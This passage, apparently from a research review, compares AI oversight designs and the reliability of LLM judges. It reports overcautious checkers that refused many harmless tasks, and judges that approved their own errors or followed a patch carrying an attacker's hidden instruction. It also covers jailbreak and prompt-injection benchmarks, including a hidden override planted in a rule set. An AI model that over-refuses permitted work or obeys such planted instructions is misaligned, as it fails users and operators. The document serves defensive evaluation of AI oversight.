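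Defaults are also easier to extend. Adding a value to SAFi takes weight from the existing ones, but adding a default leaves the others unchanged. If the bank later let its licensed advisers use the same assistant, it could add a reason that overrides the ban for them and keep the ban for everyone else. Outsiders may also find a default easier to challenge. A patient's family can argue that foreseeable harm should come before the patient's wishes much more easily than they can argue that a weight should be 0.3 instead of 0.2.

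The drawback is that a priority ignores how serious the harm is. If reporting has priority over privacy, it overrides privacy whether the patient is threatening suicide or planning to run on a sprained ankle, as long as both count as foreseeable harm. An operator could write separate defaults for serious and minor harm, but would then need more and more of them. A weighted score can at least fall further when the harm is worse.

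Defaults also don't remove the need for judgement about language. Someone or something must decide whether a message reveals a location, or whether a reply amounts to personal advice, before the logic can start. Jahn and colleagues require explicit logic in the moral module but allow neural components to help the guard interpret what it observes, and they accept that the guard's check may be "probabilistic at best".

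One of the researchers, Lisa Dargasz, has written proof-of-concept programs for reinforcement learning and for language models. The team is still building the full system and plans to measure how much GRACE slows an agent down or makes it worse at its task, how reliably the agent follows the rules, and whether the system can learn from real human advisors.

### Letting the user choose the rules

Watson and colleagues named their Superego agent after Freud's term for the part of the mind that acts as a conscience. The user picks from ready-made sets of rules called Creed Constitutions, such as those for vegans, for people who keep Jewish dietary law or for material suitable for schoolchildren. The user also sets how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). Another set of rules, the *universal ethical floor*, applies whatever the user chooses.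 When the working agent, called the inner agent, proposes a plan, the Superego can allow it, block it, suggest a change or ask the user what to do.

This works well for meal planning but less well for a bank. If the ban on personal advice were a creed, a customer who wanted a house price could lower it to 1, so the bank would have to put the ban in the floor.

Watson and colleagues ran two benchmarks, with the floor as the Superego's only constitution. They took human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, along with similar harmless ones. Where a table cell has two figures, the later one was measured after the Superego's instructions were revised.

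| Measure | Inner agent | Alone | With the Superego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 120 prompts) | about 12% | about 2% |
| Successful jailbreaks | Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 4,000 prompts) | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Successful jailbreaks | GPT-4o (4,000 prompts) | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| Harmful tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100%, later 96.6% |
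| Harmless tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75%, later about 50% |
| Harmless tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 2.3% | about 52%, later 2.27% |

The abstract reports a 100% refusal rate for harmful tasks, but that result dates from before the final revision, when the Superego also refused a large share of the harmless tasks. The later result for Claude Sonnet 4 is much more useful because the Superego stopped 170 of 176 harmful tasks without refusing more harmless ones than the model did alone. For Gemini, the lowest reported refusal rate on harmless tasks is still about 50%, so few people would want to use that version.

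Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 refusals of supposedly harmless tasks and judged 11 justified, including one of a request to download YouTube videos and repost them. They considered only five to be clear errors. But they were grading their own system, and they revised its instructions after seeing how it did on the AgentHarm benchmark. One revision told the Superego to assume that anyone with access to an account is authorised to use it. That fits the benchmark's harmless tasks, but it would also help someone who had stolen the account. Testing on new tasks would have shown whether the revisions helped more generally.

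The benchmarks also can't show how much the second agent contributed, because the results include no version in which the inner agent's own instructions contained the floor, as those of SAFi's plain model did. Some of the improvement may come from the rules alone.

One of the six harmful tasks that got through suggests that a reviewer needs to know what the agent it reviews can do. The task was to check a clinic's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and confirm the paid ones. The Superego mistook this for fraud prevention. Watson and colleagues suggest that it may not have known the inner agent could send emails, and so missed that "confirm" meant writing to the buyers.

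The creeds are largely untested. Watson and colleagues describe a planned experiment in which the Superego would have to stop a shopping agent from buying nuts for someone with an allergy, but they report no results. They did test a picnic-planning task with 28 creeds loaded at once. The inner agent drew on only a few and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that didn't exist. Watson and colleagues suggest limiting how many creeds can be active at a time.

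### The instruction to write about trees

In another informal test, Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in a creed. Whenever a user asked about a certain topic, the Superego was to override the request and have the inner agent write a poem about trees. The Superego obeyed at first, but when users triggered the instruction several times in a short period, it began to treat the attempts as suspicious and refused. It obeyed again after the researchers edited the floor to allow such overrides.

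Watson and colleagues call this "intuitive suspicion" and think it could become a useful part of oversight. They don't report how many times they ran the test, so the change could partly be random variation. A simpler possible explanation is that repeated attempts to trigger a strange override resemble a jailbreak, which models learn to resist in training.

The first response matters more to an operator than the later ones. Watson and colleagues have built a prototype marketplace where people can publish creeds and adapt each other's. Someone could take a popular vegan creed and add a line that steers users towards one company's products, and the Superego might follow it until the pattern looked odd. The later refusals also have a drawback, because a checker that stops applying a strange rule might also stop applying a legitimate one that looks strange, such as a ban on the word "example".

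### Checking the steps of an argument

Seck's Cognitive Core checks the reasoning that leads to an answer, because a finished answer can read well even if the system never looked up the facts it needed. It builds each decision from nine kinds of step, including retrieving evidence, verifying it against rules, deliberating and challenging the result. Every step returns a fixed set of fields. A verification step, for example, must list the rules it checked and any violations. Code then calculates the share of applicable rules the step covered, so a model can't raise its score by claiming to have been thorough.

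A final governance step uses this record to set how much human review the case needs. Some decisions take effect automatically, some take effect subject to spot checks, and the rest wait until a person has reviewed them. Code enforces parts of the order. For example, a challenge step always follows the written decision, and the model cannot skip it.

Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against American health insurers that had refused to approve a treatment in advance. The possible correct decisions were to overturn the refusal, uphold it, split it or send it back because the notice was defective. For comparison, he gave the same documents to Gemini 2.5 Flash with two ordinary prompting methods. His version of ReAct produced a decision in a single call, and Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan first.

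He reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 of the 11 cases correctly, ReAct 6 and Plan-and-Solve 5, but his case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. Cognitive Core leads by the same margins in both counts. However, he chose the cases to expose weaknesses that his design addresses, and he acknowledges that 11 cases are too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

Seck puts more weight on *silent errors*, wrong decisions that take effect without being flagged for review. He counts none for Cognitive Core, because it paused both of the cases it got wrong. But it paused seven of the 11 cases, and seven picked at random would have included both errors 38% of the time. The baselines had no way to ask for a review, so all their errors were silent. Cognitive Core was right on the four cases it didn't pause, but with so few cases, its true error rate on unpaused cases could be as high as 60%.

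In one case the review steps turned a correct decision into a wrong one, as some revisions did in the Reflect experiments. A patient had asked for surgery at two levels of the spine, and only one met the insurer's criteria, so the right decision was to approve that level and refuse the other. Cognitive Core reached that decision, but its challenge step criticized it, another step accepted the criticism, and the system changed its answer to approve both levels. After a second failed challenge, the system sent the case to a person.

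The extra steps also take time. Seck gives timings for four appeals, which took between five and just over eight minutes, while the simpler methods took less than a minute and a half. The delay hardly matters for an insurance appeal, but a customer waiting in a chat window would probably give up.

### Writing the test before the feature

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, "release" means shipping a new version of the software, not sending a draft to a user. Deepak Soni, who developed Antaḥkaraṇa, writes an acceptance test for each new capability before he builds it. The test must check a claim that could turn out false, and code must be able to mark it as passed or failed. Every later version must also pass all the earlier tests.

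Like SAFi, Antaḥkaraṇa takes its parts from an old account of the mind, though an Indian one. *Manas* scores how new and risky a proposed action is, and *buddhi* decides whether to allow it. If *buddhi* allows the action, it issues a token that works once and only for that action. Tools reject any request without a token, so an agent couldn't use the approval of one email to send another.

Soni also requires that a warning from a safety classifier can only raise the risk score, so other signals can't offset it. This avoids the main weakness of SAFi's average, although Soni's system measures risk instead of scoring a draft against an operator's list of values.

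Soni first declared that instructions planted by an attacker must never cause a real action, then let a language model draft actions. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the system blocked all 432 attacks in a collection of 500 cases. His result doesn't cover the other 68 cases, so it doesn't show how often the system blocks harmless actions.

To test the token rule, he used code to examine all 291 states that a simplified model of the control logic can reach, and no action got past the check in any of them. He then broke the model in three ways to confirm that the code could detect failures, and it detected all three. Over six further releases, the test collection grew from 122 to 563 tests, and the original safety rules continued to hold.

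These results are good evidence that actions can't bypass the check, within the limits of the simplified model. They are much weaker evidence about whether the check makes good decisions, because the proof doesn't cover the component that scores risk. If manas rates a harmful email as routine, buddhi will issue a token for it and every proven property will still hold. Soni wrote both the system and the tests, and he calls the results "self-graded". He plans a public challenge in which outsiders attack the system and a program checks whether they succeeded.

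Another of his rules is that the system may make its own policy stricter without asking, but needs a person's approval to loosen it. In a demonstration, it lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. The approval requirement protects against a system gradually relaxing its own limits. But if a Fiduciary worked this way, each near miss could make it more cautious, and it might end up refusing ordinary mortgage questions before anyone noticed. The acceptance tests would prevent this only if they also limited false blocks.

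SAFi's operators could declare tests in advance without adopting the runtime. For example, before changing the Conscience's rubric, a bank could write down that none of the released answers to 200 new trap questions may contain a price range, and that at least 95% of ordinary questions about borrowing must get a full answer.

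## How well language models judge drafts, including their own

Every system that checks drafts with a language model assumes that models recognise violations more reliably than they avoid them. *Reflect* states this assumption explicitly and attributes the difference to how models use text already in their context. A checker has the whole draft in its context, which a generator lacks while it is still choosing words.

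Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Solving an equation may take many steps, for example, but checking a solution only takes substitution. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this advantage doesn't carry over to every task. To check which side of the body a scan shows, a model has to read the scan again, and it may have just misread it. Checking a draft against stated values can involve both kinds of task. Checking for a disclaimer is simple, but judging whether advice about an emergency fund is prudent takes the same grasp of risk as writing prudent advice.

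The assumption should fail most badly when the generator and the checker misread a value in the same way, because the check then won't catch the error.

### What gets through and what gets blocked

Suppose a draft violates a value with probability $p$, and the checker passes a violating draft with probability $q$. Violations then reach users at the rate

$$p \times q$$

If 2% of drafts violate a value and the checker passes one in ten of those, users see 2 violations per 1,000 drafts. The relevant miss rate, $q$, is the share of this generator's violations that the checker passes, which may be much higher than the share it passes of violations in general.

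For example, suppose 20 of the Fiduciary's 1,000 drafts give personal advice. Ten are slips, where the model would recognise the figure as advice if asked, and ten are misreadings, where it would not. A second copy of the same model might catch 95% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings. On average it would release half a slip and nine misreadings, or 9.5 of the 20 violations, so $q$ is 0.475. If a better generator made no slips, $p$ would halve but $q$ would rise to 0.9. Users would still see 9 violations per 1,000 drafts, down from 9.5.

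The checker also makes mistakes on good drafts. The table assumes that it catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of good drafts.

| Violations per 1,000 drafts | Bad drafts stopped | Bad drafts released | Good drafts blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | about 10 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | about 10 | 85% |

The same checker looks precise on a test full of violations, but most of the drafts it blocks in ordinary use are good. A stricter setting can also block many more good drafts. If catching 95% of violations meant blocking 3% of good drafts, then with 20 violations the checker would stop one more bad draft and about 20 more good ones. That may be acceptable if a block only triggers a rewrite, but less so if the user gets a refusal.

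### Correcting an answer without outside help

Huang and colleagues (2023) examined whether models can correct their own reasoning without outside evidence, such as a test result, of whether they were right. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites their work for the finding that models give worse feedback on their own answers without such evidence. Other researchers have traced the problem to models failing to detect or locate their errors.

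Tsui asked whether models lack the knowledge to correct an error or have it but don't use it. He put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model will usually object when a user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but it often ends its reply without a correction when the claim is already in that reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the share of errors corrected was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models had the knowledge. Tsui attributes the gap to the training data, because the typical example in common instruction datasets doesn't show a writer catching a mistake.

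This is a good reason to judge a draft in a separate call. But Tsui planted those errors, many of which the model would never have made. He also collected errors that models had made naturally in maths and factual answers. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of these errors behaved like the misreadings described above, rather than the slips that a new call helps with.

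### Leniency towards one's own drafts

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had three models judge summaries, and linked a model's preference for its own text to its ability to recognise that text. Later studies found smaller effects. According to the review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on tasks with a known solution, those answers were mostly right. Yang and colleagues had 20 models compare their own answers with another model's answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the other model's.

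Preference is only indirect evidence about $q$, because a gate doesn't choose between two answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured something much closer to $q$ by counting how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a higher ratio means the judge is more lenient with its own outputs. The table gives the ratios for four of their 12 judges, with an asterisk where the 95% interval includes 1.

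| Judge | Simple instructions, such as "no commas" | Code | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30* | 5.97 | 1.00* |
| GPT-5 | 1.47* | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98* | 1.78 | 0.93* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12* | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio on code is so large partly because it judged 97% of the code criteria correctly. It rarely passed another model's failures, so passing even a modest number of its own would produce a large ratio. The medical results are closer to SAFi's work, and there gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the drafts in Amaya's benchmark, judged its own output no more leniently than other models'. These results are less certain, though, because Pombal and colleagues had no correct answers for medical chat and used the majority verdict of five models, including gpt-oss-120b.

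On the medical questions, judges were more lenient on criteria that penalise an answer for doing something. A constitution's ban on personal advice would be a criterion of this kind. On the simple instructions, judges were slightly more lenient toward their own answers when they saw one criterion at a time, although judging each criterion in a separate call can improve accuracy in other ways.

Models also judge a draft differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code patches and rate them. When the patch appeared in a new conversation as material from the user, the models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it, and to 92% when it did so in its next turn. In one setting, a model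 was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's hidden instruction. Giving models more room to reason made no consistent difference.

Reflect-Reasoning and Answer-Then-Check both judge a draft in the same reply that contains it, so they are vulnerable to this problem, although their training may reduce it. SAFi should avoid it by writing and judging drafts in separate calls. Operators could easily miss the leniency in testing, because it was much weaker when another model had written the patch. A bank that tests its checker on a stock set of bad answers may therefore see better results than it would on its own generator's drafts.

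Telling a model that it wrote the patch usually changed the ratings by less than half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) did find that such labels shift scores, in directions that depend on what the judge is rating, but it tested research proposals and choices of narrative rather than code. Leaving the author's name out of the checker's prompt is easy and avoids any bias from such labels.

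Even in a fresh call that doesn't name the author, a model is more likely to accept its own errors than another model's. Jin and colleagues had six small models that answer questions about medical images judge wrong answers from all six. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. These were small models working on difficult images, so the rates are weak evidence of how a large model would judge financial text. But a model that misreads an image the same way when answering and judging would produce this pattern even without favouring its own answers.

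Repeating the loop of checking and correction for five rounds fixed at most 6% of the answers that started out wrong. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of those answers were still wrong at the end, and the checker had approved them.

### Whether a different model catches more

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as checkers of their own and other models' answers on nine benchmarks. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating answers until the checker accepted one. The calculated gain was largest with a checker from a different model family, smaller with a relative of the generator, and smallest when the generator checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

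Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from checking their finished answers because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but in 1% to 2% of those from two older families. If so, the case for using a different model as the checker is even stronger when the generator reasons before answering. However, checking helped most in maths and logic, and less on commonsense and factual questions, which are closer to judging prudence.

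Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have given the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

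Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem when current models judged against written criteria. They had three language models from different companies and Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities without explanations, make the same 5,003 judgements. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with people.

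Some of these may not be errors of judgement. The human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, while the model judges had versions that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, so the judges may have lacked conventions that the raters knew. A bank's checker is often in the same position. If the bank's compliance staff all know that a price range counts as advice but nobody has written it down, three models from three companies could all miss it.

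The result also bears on screening drafts with a small classifier before they reach the Conscience. Rao and Callison-Burch tried such arrangements and gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The larger benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifier. Screening is also less risky than it seems, because the classifier and the Conscience share errors, and the Conscience would probably have passed many of the bad drafts that the classifier confidently let through.

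Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add. Suppose three checkers each pass 10% of violations, and a draft goes out only if all three pass it. If their errors were independent, one violation in 1,000 would get through. If half of each checker's misses came from a misreading that all three share, about 50 in 1,000 would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports such dependence across many combinations of judges, and finds that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a vote among five model families reduced self-leniency but didn't remove it, and most of the benefit came from including accurate judges.

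Asking the judge a different question may help more than adding judges. Jin and colleagues had the model turn an accepted answer into a small, specific test, such as whether a feature is on the left or the right, and look for that feature without seeing the answer. For the Fiduciary, the checker could list every figure in the draft and its source, and code could then stop any figure calculated from the user's salary. In an early version of Jin and colleagues' test, their method caught 24% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. Those rates are worthwhile when many accepted answers are wrong, but with 970 good drafts and 2 bad ones left after a first check, they would catch an average of about half a bad draft and block about 117 good ones.

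### Judges that should have withheld a verdict

An operator could tell the checker to refer unclear drafts to a person, but this only works if the checker uses that option. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether judges use a similar option in fact-checking. The judges read a claim and a set of evidence, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient.

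One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The benchmark's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then tested four newer judges on 150 claims with that label. One prompt described when to answer "conflicting", told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. With it, the judges chose a side on 21% to 48% of the claims, gpt-oss-120b most often. With a prompt that only named and briefly explained the four options, they chose a side on 59% to 64%. Operators who want referrals should therefore tell the judge in detail when to make them, and still expect it to miss some.

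Confidence scores were a poor substitute, because the original panel's average confidence was nearly as high when it wrongly chose a side (0.90) as when it was right to choose one (0.93). An operator who referred only drafts with low confidence scores from SAFi's Conscience would probably miss many of the unclear ones.

Majority voting also hid some of the judges' doubt. In 13 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly chose a side, one judge had declined to choose, but the other two outvoted it. Labeling a claim "conflicting" whenever any judge did cut these mistakes from 18.7% of the conflicting claims to 10%, but it also lowered the share of clear claims that the panel judged correctly from 78% to 67%.

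### Whether a critique gives the real reason

An auditor reads a critique to learn why the checker reached its verdict. In Reflect, the model writes the critique after the scores, so the critique can't have caused them. In Reflect-Reasoning, the model also writes the full critique after it decides to revise.

A judge that writes its reasons first can still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. In another of Xu's tests, each judge listed the evidence on both sides and then gave a verdict with its own list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 of the claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against its choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases. The lists usually included two items against the verdict, so these weren't stray remarks. Listing the evidence did help three of the four judges choose a side less often on these claims.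 But while GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 such mistakes, it made 11 new ones by calling one-sided evidence conflicting.

Xu also tried to measure a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to its possible verdicts. The judge wrote its reasoning first, and that reasoning had already determined the verdict, so the chosen word had a probability of at least 0.99998. So the text before a verdict can strongly influence the verdict and still leave out whatever made the judge favour one side.

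A bank can test a critique without looking inside the model. If the critique objects to a price range, the bank can delete the range, leave the rest of the draft alone and run the check again. If the score doesn't improve, the range probably wasn't the main reason for the score. Even a critique that fails this test may be useful, because a person can check whether the draft contains the figure the critique mentions.

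### What agreement with people establishes

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, as Bell and colleagues did for both Reflect methods. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* acknowledges that following a principle has no verifiable right answer, and the tests left out legal questions because the judge was hard to validate on them.

A language model can agree with people without judging well. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets contained answers to general questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. The language models matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of the other raters only 55% of the time. But a rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%, and none of the models did significantly better.

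Agreement can also come almost entirely from the easy cases. Xu began a human review of the fact-checking labels, in which two people read the same 20 claims and decided whether the evidence really conflicted. They agreed on 15 claims, and found no conflict in any of them. One reviewer found conflicts in three of the remaining claims, and the other reviewer found conflicts in the other two. Twenty claims are too few to estimate a rate, and Xu doesn't treat the benchmark's labels as confirmed by people. Similarly, two compliance officers at a bank might agree on almost every draft but never on which ones give personal advice.

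An agreement figure measured on one hosting service may not hold for the same model on another. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two services with the same prompt and no deliberate randomness, the verdicts matched on only 78% of claims.

When people disagree about a value, agreement with the majority shows that a judge can predict the more common view. Suppose five compliance officers split three to two on whether "many buyers on your salary look at homes around $265,000" is personal advice. A checker that agrees with the three gets full marks, and one that refers the draft to a person gets none, even though the bank may want a referral. Reporting unanimous and split cases separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, at least shows how much of a score depends on such questions. The bank can also settle the question by stating in the rubric that any price based on the user's salary counts as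 advice. Human reviewers would then judge whether the checker applies the bank's decision, and they are much more likely to agree on that.
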